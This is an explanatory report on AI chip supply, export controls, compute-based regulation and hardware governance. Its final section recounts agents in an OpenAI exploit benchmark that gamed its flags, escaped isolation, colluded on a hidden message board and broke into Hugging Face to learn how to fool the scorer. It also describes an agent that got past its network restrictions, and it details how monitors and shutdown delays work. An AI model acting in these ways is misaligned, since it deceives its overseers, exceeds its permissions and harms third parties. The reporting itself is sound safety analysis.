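The next system, the Atlas 950, links 8,192 chips and is due by the end of 2026. Its peak speed at 4 bits is about 16,400 petaFLOP/s, equal to some 470 of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs, or six and a half racks of them. But the chips can't all exchange data at full speed at once. Huawei puts 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and 8 pods in the system, and data moving between pods shares links with other traffic. In Nvidia's rack, all 72 GPUs can send data at full speed at once.

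How much this reduces performance depends on the program. A mixture-of-experts model suits the big system fairly well, since each chip can hold a few of the model's sub-networks and exchange many small messages with the other chips. Other programs may spend much of their time waiting. Huawei hasn't published measurements that would show how well distant chips communicate.

Huawei's software is also a weakness. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips. The peak speeds above therefore overstate how well Huawei's chips work in practice.

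### Export controls since 2022

The United States restricted sales of chipmaking machines and sales to Huawei before it restricted AI chips in general. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences for advanced chips going to China, and it tightened the rules a year later. Nvidia responded with the H20, a weaker chip that complied. China bought nearly $18 billion worth, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

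Policy then changed several times. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended licensing to most of the world and to the parameters of closed AI models (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, 2025). The Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 to China in April and announced in May that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. In July it allowed H20 sales again, but China then restricted imports of the chip.

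In January 2026 the United States loosened its export controls further. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips like Nvidia's H200, which is much stronger than the H20. The text in the Federal Register limits a seller's shipments of a product to China to half of what it ships to customers in the United States. If American customers bought a million H200s, China could buy 500,000, equal to more than half of Huawei's expected output this year.

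A senior US Commerce Department official told Congress in July that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026).

Meanwhile, the department has been tightening the rules for Chinese companies outside China. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the collapse of the AI Diffusion Rule had left exporters unsure whether a 2023 licence requirement for such companies still applied. Official guidance in May 2026 confirmed that it did. But a Chinese company that couldn't buy an Nvidia chip could still rent time on one in somebody else's data centre abroad.

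A rule of 16 November 2026 is meant to close that gap. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that its purpose is to stop companies from China and other countries under American arms embargoes from training advanced models on American chips overseas. Data centres must find out who owns their customers. Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences as well, because the Commerce Department sees a high risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. The rule came out just before President Trump met President Xi, and given the record of the past two years, it may not last.

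### How many chips reached China illegally

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total AI computing power. It would also be slightly more than Huawei's entire 2025 output, if Huawei's 800,000 chips averaged no more than 0.8 of an H100 each.

The range is wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Prosecutors and journalists have described cases involving nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, but some of those allegations may be false and some of the chips may never have arrived. If 130,000 did arrive, and these known cases are a quarter of the total, which is Epoch AI's middle assumption, then smugglers brought in 520,000. The total would be 1.3 million if the known cases are a tenth of it, and about 160,000 if they are 80%.

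Epoch AI's second estimate, based on the number of sellers inside China and how much each one sells, had a middle figure of 700,000. The two estimates agree reasonably well, though both rely on some of the same news reports. A later check, listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, found a mismatch in trade records consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. None of these figures includes chips that Chinese companies rented abroad.

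### Do the controls slow China or build up a rival industry?

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues for keeping the controls. It made deliberately generous assumptions about Huawei's output: 800,000 AI chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate, and 2 million in 2026. It found that Huawei would still produce only 5% of Nvidia's computing power in 2025 and 4% in 2026. Later evidence supports this argument. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei did make 800,000 chips in 2025, and Huawei's share is still below 4% this year.

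Supporters also want governments to remain able to regulate the supply of chips. As long as AI chips depend on TSMC and ASML, the United States and its allies can require licences, count chips, and perhaps one day insist on built-in location checks. They could do none of this with chips from a wholly Chinese supply chain.

Critics reply that the controls are creating that supply chain. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* reports Eric Xu telling the audience that export controls had forced Huawei to build its own supply chain. Customers have also turned to Chinese suppliers. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reported in June 2026 that the two companies were set to dominate the country's market for AI servers. Xu has since said that Huawei's Ascend chips already outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026).

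A protected market lets Huawei sell enough chips to recover the cost of designing them, which every other challenger to Nvidia has struggled to do. If Huawei sells 1.5 million chips a year at an average of $15,000, it takes in $22.5 billion, and a $1 billion design adds about $670 to the cost of each chip. Chinese developers with no better option also have to make Huawei's software work. They will find its faults, and Epoch AI thinks their feedback could improve Ascend chips faster than the specifications suggest.

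At the moment, though, Huawei has enough money and customers. It lacks fast memory and the ability to print fine circuits, and the controls restrict both. The critics' case is therefore stronger for the 2030s than for the next few years, and it is strongest for memory. Huawei used memory from Samsung and SK Hynix while it could get it, so it had little reason to wait for CXMT's. CXMT can now sell all the high-bandwidth memory it can make, and SemiAnalysis expects it to put 20 times as many wafers a month into that memory by 2028 as it did at the end of 2025.

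Much of the Chinese industry would probably exist without the controls. The Big Fund dates from 2014, and Huawei released the first version of its AI software in 2018, four years before the United States restricted AI chips in general. Beijing itself also protects the market from foreign chips, as it did when it limited imports of the H20. The controls have surely added to Huawei's sales, but nobody has a good estimate of how much.

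### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The H200 is the closest thing to a test of whether American export controls create a protected market for Chinese chips. The United States has approved some sales, but few chips have shipped. If Chinese companies want the chips and their own government is refusing them, then Beijing is largely responsible for the protected market, and lifting American controls wouldn't shrink it much. If the American conditions are deterring buyers, critics of the controls have a stronger case. Figures for licence applications, approvals, orders and refused imports would show which explanation is right. If large sales go through, a drop in orders for Huawei's Ascend chips would mean that the controls had been driving customers to Huawei.

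Huawei's output in 2027 will test whether the controls slow China down, because its stockpile of foreign memory should be gone by then. If Huawei has to cut production or use slower memory in its chips, the controls on memory are working. If it still makes several million fast chips a year, Epoch AI has badly underestimated Chinese memory makers, and the controls have delayed China less than their supporters think.

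The controls cover some chipmaking tools and not others, which allows another comparison. The machines that bond stacked layers of silicon are mostly uncontrolled. China has been buying many more of them from Besi, a leading maker, and its share of Besi's sales rose from about 27% in early 2025 to 45% by the end of the year. The Chinese toolmaker Naura nevertheless unveiled its own version in March 2026. If Chinese companies replace uncontrolled foreign tools about as fast as controlled ones, state policy is driving the effort more than the controls are. This wouldn't be a clean test, because fear of future controls could produce the same result.

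Whether governments can keep control of Huawei's AI chips depends on where the company sells them. Huawei has been exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). It has few chips to export as long as it can't meet demand in China. Large exports would give buyers in other countries a source of AI computing power that American licences don't cover.

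All of these tests need better figures than anyone has published. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government can't know how China uses its computing power unless sellers and data centres have to identify their customers. The November rule requires data centres abroad to do some of this, but it won't reveal anything about chips already inside China.

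## Legal limits based on training compute when compute gets cheaper

American export licences and Chinese import limits control who can buy chips. Other laws use training compute to determine which models need supervision.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons why compute is easier to regulate than training data, algorithms or trained models, which people can copy as files. Compute is detectable, because a large training run needs a big site and a lot of electricity. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) puts the power demand of the largest runs at well over 100 megawatts, enough for about 80,000 households. Compute is also excludable, meaning that a government can stop someone from getting the chips. Finally, it is quantifiable, because a developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts. A law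 can therefore apply before anyone knows what the finished model can do.

The industry's dependence on TSMC and ASML also helps oversight, because governments have only a few companies to supervise. That could change if ARIA's teams succeed in making good AI hardware in older factories.

### The lines at 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that it will. The developer must also test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from theft. These duties apply to open-weight models too.

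A developer whose model is above the compute threshold can argue that it is less capable than the most advanced models and should be exempt, and the Commission can impose the same duties on a model below the threshold. The Commission also uses 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model is "general-purpose", which brings lighter duties such as documentation and a summary of the training data.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). If Anthropic's latest quarterly revenue of $17.0 billion held for a year, a 3% fine would be about $2 billion.

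California's SB 53 starts at 10^26 training operations. According to a California State Assembly analysis, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and a transparency report for each model they release. Smaller developers above the compute threshold publish only a high-level report. The law requires developers to explain what, if anything, they do about these risks, but it doesn't set safety standards.

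New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed amendments to in March, takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amended act uses the same training compute threshold as California, 10^26 operations, and its heavier duties also depend on revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

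Grok 4's training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, was 50 times the European threshold and five times the American ones.

### How developers count

Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) allow two methods. One is the familiar rule of 6 × parameters × training tokens. The other starts from the hardware:

training compute = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time they run in seconds, H their peak speed in FLOP/s, and U the fraction of that speed they actually reach. One example in the guidelines is a language model that took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s. The Commission uses a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s and assumes 50% utilisation, so

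370,000 × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.5 ≈ 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP

Developers must also decide which computations to include. If a model generates 100 practice texts and the developer keeps the best 10 for training, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. Failed experiments don't count, and neither does training a larger model whose answers a smaller model learns to imitate. A small model can therefore benefit from a lot of computation that isn't included in its total.

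The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%. A model reported at 8 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have used 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP in training, just above the 10^25 threshold. Ansari points out that regulators rely on developers' own figures and have no independent technical way to check them.

### What it costs to reach a line

A rough estimate of the cost of 10^26 FLOP needs only a chip's speed and its rental price. Suppose an H100 does 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP/s, which is about 40% of its peak, and rents for $2 an hour. Then

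10^26 / (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 69 million chip-hours

which costs about $139 million. With 100,000 chips the run would take 29 days.

Both inputs are assumptions. At the Commission's 50% utilisation the cost falls to $112 million, and at $3 an hour it rises to $208 million. The estimate is below the full cost of developing a model because it leaves out staff and experiments. It fits reasonably well with a California Legislature analysis, which describes the companies covered by SB 53 as spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

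The table shows how the cost changes if price-performance keeps doubling every 2.5 years, and if hardware becomes a thousand times cheaper, as ARIA hopes.

| Training compute | Cost today | After five years of normal progress | After a thousandfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | $139,000 | $35,000 | $139 |
| 10^25 FLOP | $13.9 million | $3.5 million | $13,900 |
| 10^26 FLOP | $139 million | $35 million | $139,000 |

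At Epoch AI's faster rate of 49% a year, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $19 million after five years.

Cheaper hardware lets more developers train models above a legal compute threshold. It doesn't move any model below the threshold, because a training run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP has the same number of operations whatever it costs. If the price of compute fell a thousandfold, training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP would cost what it now costs to train one with around a billion parameters, and regulators would have far more developers to supervise.

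Switching to shorter number formats also makes a training run cheaper without reducing its official operation count, because the Commission counts every operation equally, whether it uses 16-bit or 4-bit numbers.

Many of the new developers would have little revenue. California's revenue test makes little difference while only rich companies can afford 10^26 FLOP. Once that much compute costs $35 million, a start-up could train a model as large as those of 2025 and have to give the state only a high-level report. That may be reasonable if such models are ordinary by then, but it would be a serious gap in the law if they can still do great harm.

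Limits on speed or cost weaken as hardware improves. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports on computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second. By Nvidia's peak ratings, reaching that speed takes 50,000 H100s using 8-bit numbers, but fewer than 2,900 Rubin GPUs using 4-bit numbers.

Under California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, a model had to pass two tests to be covered. According to a California State Assembly analysis, its training had to use more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million at the market price of cloud computing when training started. At the assumed prices, a run of exactly 10^26 FLOP would drop below $100 million in about 14 months, and in five years $100 million would buy 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP. A cost test therefore keeps the law focused on the biggest spenders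 and exempts other developers as prices fall. New York's law originally had both tests, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, but the final version dropped the cost test.

### Better algorithms take models below the line

Algorithms have the opposite effect to hardware, because they reduce the number of operations that a given capability needs. If they improve threefold a year, then after three years a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 FLOP today will need

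10^26 / 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP

That is below both the American and European thresholds. With Epoch AI's range of 2 to 6 times a year, the result is from 1.3 × 10^25, which is still above the European threshold, to 4.6 × 10^23.

Hardware also gets cheaper by a factor of about 2.3 over those three years. The training run that costs $139 million today would then cost roughly $2 million, and its developer wouldn't have to notify the Commission unless the Commission designated the model.

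Some dangerous models never needed much compute to train. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts protein shapes, took about 10^20 FLOP, or $139 of H100 time at the assumed prices. Similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon.

Training thresholds also don't count the computation a model uses when it runs. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) gives the example of a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in one attempt, but perhaps only 10^24 if it can reason at length or try many times. According to *Small models, big threats* (2026), such techniques are spreading abilities from large systems to models that run on consumer devices.

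Ansari still thinks thresholds are useful as a first screen, but Hooker, who developed the idea of the hardware lottery, argues that training compute has no stable relationship with risk. Testing what models can do would be a better guide, but it requires a finished or nearly finished model, and someone has to decide which models to test. A compute threshold is an easy way to choose them in advance.

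### Whether to raise the line or lower it

The European Commission's *Article 51*, as it stood on 27 July 2026, still sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP. It requires the Commission to change the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, and lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons.

France and Germany want a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Researchers including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, have also supported a revision. In April 2026 the Commission had not committed to one, although tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Ansari describes one proposal to raise the threshold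 to 10^26 and review it regularly.

Raising the threshold makes sense if the law is meant for the most advanced models, which is roughly how the AI Act defines systemic risk. Training compute is growing fivefold a year, so the frontier moves from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP in about 17 months. A fixed threshold soon covers models well behind the frontier, and regulators may spend their time on paperwork for systems that nobody is worried about.

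But some dangers depend on what a model can do, regardless of how it compares with its rivals. A model that can help an amateur make a deadly virus will be just as dangerous in three years, when better models exist and training its equivalent takes only 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. To keep covering models with that capability, the legal threshold would have to fall by a factor of three each year.

No single compute threshold can cover both new dangers in the largest models and older dangers in smaller ones. A rising threshold could determine who has to look for new dangers, while tests for specific capabilities could catch the older ones. The Commission's power to designate models below the threshold already allows this, but the Commission has to learn about a model first, which gets harder as the number of developers grows.

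### Chips that don't count in FLOP

ARIA's analogue projects raise a different problem, because a grid of resistors has no natural count of floating-point operations. The Commission's hardware formula requires a peak speed in FLOP/s, so a maker of analogue chips would have to decide how to define that speed for its chips.

For an ordinary neural network, the developer can use the other formula and report the operations that a digital computer would have needed. This works less well if the physics replaces the usual calculation, as in Normal Computing's noise circuits. Inverting a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix on a digital chip takes about 2 billion operations. The noise circuit does none of them, although it needs some digital work to average its readings. A developer could therefore defend either a very large total or a very small one.

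SB 1047 counted "integer or floating-point operations", while the EU AI Act mentions only floating-point ones. Neither phrase clearly covers analogue computation, such as passing a current through a resistor. No analogue system is nearly large enough for this to matter yet, so lawmakers have time to define an equivalent measure for analogue training, for example one based on the size of the model and the amount of data.

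### Who gets a new capability first

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) argues that cheaper hardware often doesn't weaken the leading developers. The paper combines hardware price-performance and algorithmic efficiency into "compute efficiency", which measures how good a model a developer can train for a given sum of money.

When compute efficiency improves, more people can afford to train a model of any given ability, and everyone can train a better model with the same budget. Pilz and colleagues call these the access effect and the performance effect.

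Suppose a leading company has $1 billion for a training run, a mid-sized company has $10 million and a university group has $100,000. Suppose also that a dangerous capability appears only in models that cost at least $1 billion to train at today's efficiency, so only the leader can get it. If efficiency improves a hundredfold, the mid-sized company can train such a model too. The leader can then train a model that would cost $100 billion at today's efficiency, which may have another capability that nobody else can reproduce. After another hundredfold improvement, the university group can get the first capability and the mid-sized company can get the second.

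Past prices show how quickly access can spread. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the price fell by a factor of about 3.8 each year. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, a yearly fall by a factor of 3.2. Both rates are close to the fourfold yearly fall that Epoch AI's figures imply.

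Leaders can lose their advantage if performance on a task has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and more compute could add very little after that, so everyone else caught up. In other areas, a small lead is worth a lot. For example, a trading program slightly faster than its rivals can take most of the profit.

Pilz and colleagues assume in their basic model that budgets stay constant, that everyone benefits equally from new efficiency, and that developers use only AI models they trained themselves. They acknowledge that none of these assumptions is quite true. Leading developers have increased their spending faster than others, and they keep some improvements private. For example, OpenAI built its Jalapeño chip for its own use, so university groups don't benefit from it. Capabilities spread much faster through hardware that anyone can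 buy.

### How much warning governments get

Pilz and colleagues call the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious users the "critical period". Governments can use it to write rules or prepare defences. Their model doesn't put a number on it, but a simple formula does. If a follower has 1/R of the leader's budget, and compute efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the follower catches up with the leader's present model after

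t = ln R / ln g years

The table takes g as 4. In the last column the follower also doubles its budget every year, so the effective rate is 8.

| Follower's budget | Delay with a constant budget | Delay if the budget doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 of the leader's | 1.7 years | 1.1 years |
| 1/100 | 3.3 years | 2.2 years |
| 1/1,000 | 5.0 years | 3.3 years |

A sudden thousandfold fall in hardware prices would remove five years from the first column. A group with a thousandth of the leader's budget could immediately train a model equivalent to today's best, if it had the skills. The leader would also have a thousand times as much compute and might find several new capabilities in quick succession, which would give governments less time to deal with each one.

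The formula gives the delay for someone who has to train a model. For cyber capabilities, open-weight models cut the delay to the 6 to 7 months Epoch AI measured. New York's RAISE Act will take effect about 18 months after the legislature passed it in June 2025. A government that starts writing a law when a capability appears will probably finish long after the capability has spread.

Warning time also helps only if someone notices the dangerous capability. Pilz and colleagues want leading developers to test their models thoroughly and share the results with governments. Defences can then target what an attacker needs besides the model. For instance, companies that make DNA to order can check orders for dangerous sequences. Leading developers could also use their better models to find and fix software flaws before weaker models can be used to exploit them. But a better model doesn't always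 help the defender, since even an excellent protein predictor may not find a cure for a poison designed with a weaker one.

The European and American rules help early in this process because they require developers near the frontier to look for dangers and report some of what they find. That is a good reason to keep compute thresholds even though they miss many models, since new dangers are most likely to appear first in the largest training runs.

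Spreading training across many sites could make even large runs harder to detect, although Kryś and colleagues expect the companies with the most compute to stay ahead.

### Building the rules into the chip

If developers' reports aren't reliable enough, the hardware could supply some of the evidence. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a chip feature that reports or limits how people use the chip. The main proposals are location checks, usage reports, licences and off-switches.

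Location checks rely on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply reaches a server in Singapore after 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most

300 × 10 / 2 = 1,500 kilometres away

That rules out mainland China, which is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer. The method needs servers close to the chips and a key that nobody can copy. It could help enforce export controls, but it doesn't reveal what the chip is computing.

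To produce usage reports, a chip would count its own operations. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations, memory access and power. Programmers use these counters to find faults. An owner who wanted to hide a training run could interfere with them. Ansari thinks they are good enough for domestic rules where operators cooperate, but weak against a determined opponent.

A stronger design, by a researcher named Petrie, combines a licence with an off-switch. Thousands of small security blocks sit across the chip, and each holds an allowance that shrinks as the chip works. When the allowance runs out, the blocks stop the circuits around them until the owner gets a new licence. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use at most

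10,000 × 40,000 / 80 billion = 0.5%

of the transistors on an H100. Even if they raised the whole manufacturing cost by that share, a $6,400 chip would cost only $32 more. The drawback is that the blocks are spread across the chip with no single protective shell.

Another design puts one "guarantee processor" in a sealed case, where it checks everything that goes into or out of the AI chip. This processor is easier to protect, but the system depends on that one part, and nobody has published a measurement of how much it would slow the chip.

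Ansari rates these on-chip meters as still needing research, with no working prototype. Several methods outside the chip are more advanced:

| Method | Readiness, according to Ansari | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing records | Usable now | Miss privately owned chips |
| Software that recognises training from power and network use | Usable now with cooperative operators | Untested against people who disguise their work |
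| Identity checks on cloud customers | Near-term | Customers can divide work among several providers |
| Electricity monitoring | Usable now for rough detection | Can't tell AI from other heavy computing |
| On-chip meters | Needs research | No working prototype |

The recognition software identified AI training correctly 95% of the time across ten kinds of model. But if only 1 in 100 large computing jobs were AI training and the software wrongly flagged 5% of the others, most of its flags would be wrong. Out of every 10,000 jobs, it would flag 95 correctly and 495 wrongly.

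### Privacy, security and foreign buyers

Under one proposal, cloud companies would add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning as the total approached a legal threshold. This would reveal fairly little, since the companies wouldn't look at the customer's data or code, but the totals would still show when a customer was training a big new model, which it may want to keep secret from competitors. Ansari notes that monitoring inference would be more intrusive because it can involve what individual users ask.

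Chip buyers worry more about off-switches than about meters that only report computing use. Anyone who held or stole the keys to an off-switch could shut down a customer's data centre. Nvidia argued publicly in August 2025 that built-in kill switches would create a weakness that hackers could exploit. Foreign governments may not want their hospitals or armed forces to depend on chips that Washington can disable, and some might buy from Huawei instead. A meter would avoid many of these problems, but it couldn't stop a training run that exceeded the legal limit.

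Ansari suggests aiming for chips that show signs of tampering, since making them impossible to tamper with is unrealistic. Nuclear inspectors use seals on storerooms in a similar way. A determined government can still get in, but inspectors can see from the broken seal that someone has been inside.

The Chip Security Act, as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, gave the Commerce Department 180 days from enactment to require the simplest of these features, location checks, on exported AI chips. The bill left stronger features for further study.

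### How long a new chip feature takes to spread

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip meters, and that the meters would then take another 4 years to become widespread.

Epoch AI's data on chip lifespans supports the second figure. Across five designs released since 2017, the median time between a chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years. (A frontier model here is one of the ten largest by training compute when it came out.) If chip companies began work in December 2026, the first chips with meters would arrive between mid-2028 and the end of 2030. Designs released just before then would stop being used to train frontier models between 2032 and late 2034.

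Old chips can still run models and train smaller ones after that point. Some designs have trained notable models, a broader group, as late as 6.5 years after release.

The share of computing power without meters would fall faster than those dates suggest, because chip sales are growing quickly. If every new chip had a meter and total computing power kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the share without one after t years would be 1 / 2.5^t, or 40% after one year, 16% after two and 6% after three. In practice the share would fall more slowly, since older designs stay on sale for a while and Chinese manufacturers might refuse to take part. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that new flagship Nvidia chips make up most of the installed computing power within three years.

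At the speed assumed earlier, even 1% of the 23 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia will probably ship in 2026 could do 10^26 FLOP in about 13 days. None of these chips has a secure meter.

Faster hardware progress could help here, because operators replace old chips sooner when new ones are much cheaper to run. A chip a thousand times better than today's would make existing chips almost irrelevant. If the new chips had meters from the start, regulators could see most of the world's AI computing within a few years. If they didn't, regulators would have to wait for another generation of chips, while many more people could afford to train powerful models.

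## Cheaper hardware and AI systems running outside human control

Laws based on training compute place duties on developers and assume that developers control what their models do, but OpenAI lost that control for several days in July 2026.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. The test, ExploitGym, gives each AI agent a program with a known flaw. The agent proves it has exploited the flaw by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work alone. Some of them found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. They then broke into the research systems of OpenAI and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

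METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives the best account of the scale in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files there in less than a week. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Many of these agents had impossible tasks, because nobody could exploit the flaw in the intended way. Within hours they worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But agents concluded from the published description of ExploitGym that an automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. METR found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their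 results.

OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face breach only about a week after it happened, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents had carried out the attack.

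### What the hardware contributed

OpenAI could run a great many copies of a capable model at once. The copies divided the work, and METR thinks they reached goals that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with much more time. Having many copies also made each one expendable. Some agents persuaded others that had nearly used up their computing budgets to run experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but give the group useful information.

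The agents' large reasoning budgets also mattered. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to agents that used an extremely large amount of reasoning, and Forlini reports that some had far more reasoning tokens than OpenAI's customers can use. Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) notes that the agent that started the message board passed its work to another agent with the same task and a larger budget. Cheaper inference lets more people afford budgets like these.

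Hardware explains neither the agents' cheating nor their weak isolation. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the limits of the test environment had increased during an earlier training run, and that training had rewarded this behaviour. Agents that were meant to be separate communicated through a shared service for installing software. One OpenAI team had noticed message-board activity and unauthorised internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant this was.

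A later test provides the best evidence that hardware was not the main cause. OpenAI gave a model the instructions and software controls that it uses in ChatGPT, which didn't require a different chip, and the model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases.

Slower chips might not have helped much either. The agents set up the message board on 8 July and lost access to Hugging Face on 13 July. At half the speed, those five days of work would have taken ten days and ended on 18 July, still before OpenAI's security alert on 19 July. The agents' own activity triggered that alert, so it would probably have come later too.

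### How much agents can do before somebody stops them

OpenAI has since built a faster way to stop its models. *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system is one of the precautions in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November. Training now takes place offline, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has connected to the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

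凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains why a cancelled job can keep running briefly. Control Room checks a job's permission each time the job asks a model for more output, but it caches recent permissions for a short while, so a cancelled job can continue until its cached permission expires. OpenAI wants to make the stop immediate. If Control Room fails or somebody tampers with it, the system refuses all requests.

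Suppose that 1,200 agents are running when OpenAI decides to stop them, and each produces 100 tokens a second. In 35 seconds they produce

1,200 × 100 × 35 = 4.2 million tokens

At 1,000 tokens a second, they would produce 42 million. Existing hardware is close to that speed, since Cerebras's wafers already run GPT-5.6 Sol at 750 tokens a second.

These are upper limits, because agents also wait for programs and websites to respond. If an agent writes 1,000 tokens and then waits 10 seconds for a result, each step takes 20 seconds at the slower speed and 11 at the faster one. Producing tokens ten times as fast therefore makes this agent only 1.8 times as fast overall. Agents that mostly think, or that write long programs before running them, gain much more.

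The 35 seconds start when a person or automatic system decides to intervene. Reaching that decision can take far longer. Under the rules in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), staff who receive the most serious kind of alert have 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

On 20 September, before Control Room was in place, an agent in training got around its network restrictions and began sending questions to an outside chatbot. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that an alert went off after 12 minutes and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. The table shows what 1,200 agents could produce during each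 of these delays.

| Delay | Length | Output at 100 tokens a second each | Output at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control Room, after a decision to stop | 35 seconds | 4.2 million tokens | 42 million |
| Time allowed for staff to check an alert | 30 minutes | 216 million | 2.2 billion |
| September case, from first outside question to stop | 2 hours 42 minutes | 1.2 billion | 11.7 billion |

Faster hardware also speeds up monitors. In OpenAI's monitoring, which runs on AI chips, small detectors examine a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to larger AI systems that read the agent's actions and reasoning. If a monitor needs 500 tokens to detect an attack, it still needs 500 when agents and monitors both run ten times as fast. The agent has done no more harm by then, and the alert arrives in a tenth of the time.

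The reply fails if a person then has to decide, because people still need 30 minutes, during which the faster agents produce ten times as much. The number of alerts also grows. Suppose a company completes 100,000 agent runs a day and its monitors wrongly flag one in 1,000. Checking those 100 false alarms at 30 minutes each takes 50 hours a day, or about six full-time staff. Ten times as many runs would require about 63 staff.

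Letting the monitors stop jobs themselves would remove this delay, and OpenAI says it aims for fully automatic shutdown in severe cases. But the monitors would also stop 1,000 harmless runs a day. A research laboratory can probably tolerate that, while a hospital or bank that relies on agents may insist that a human decide.

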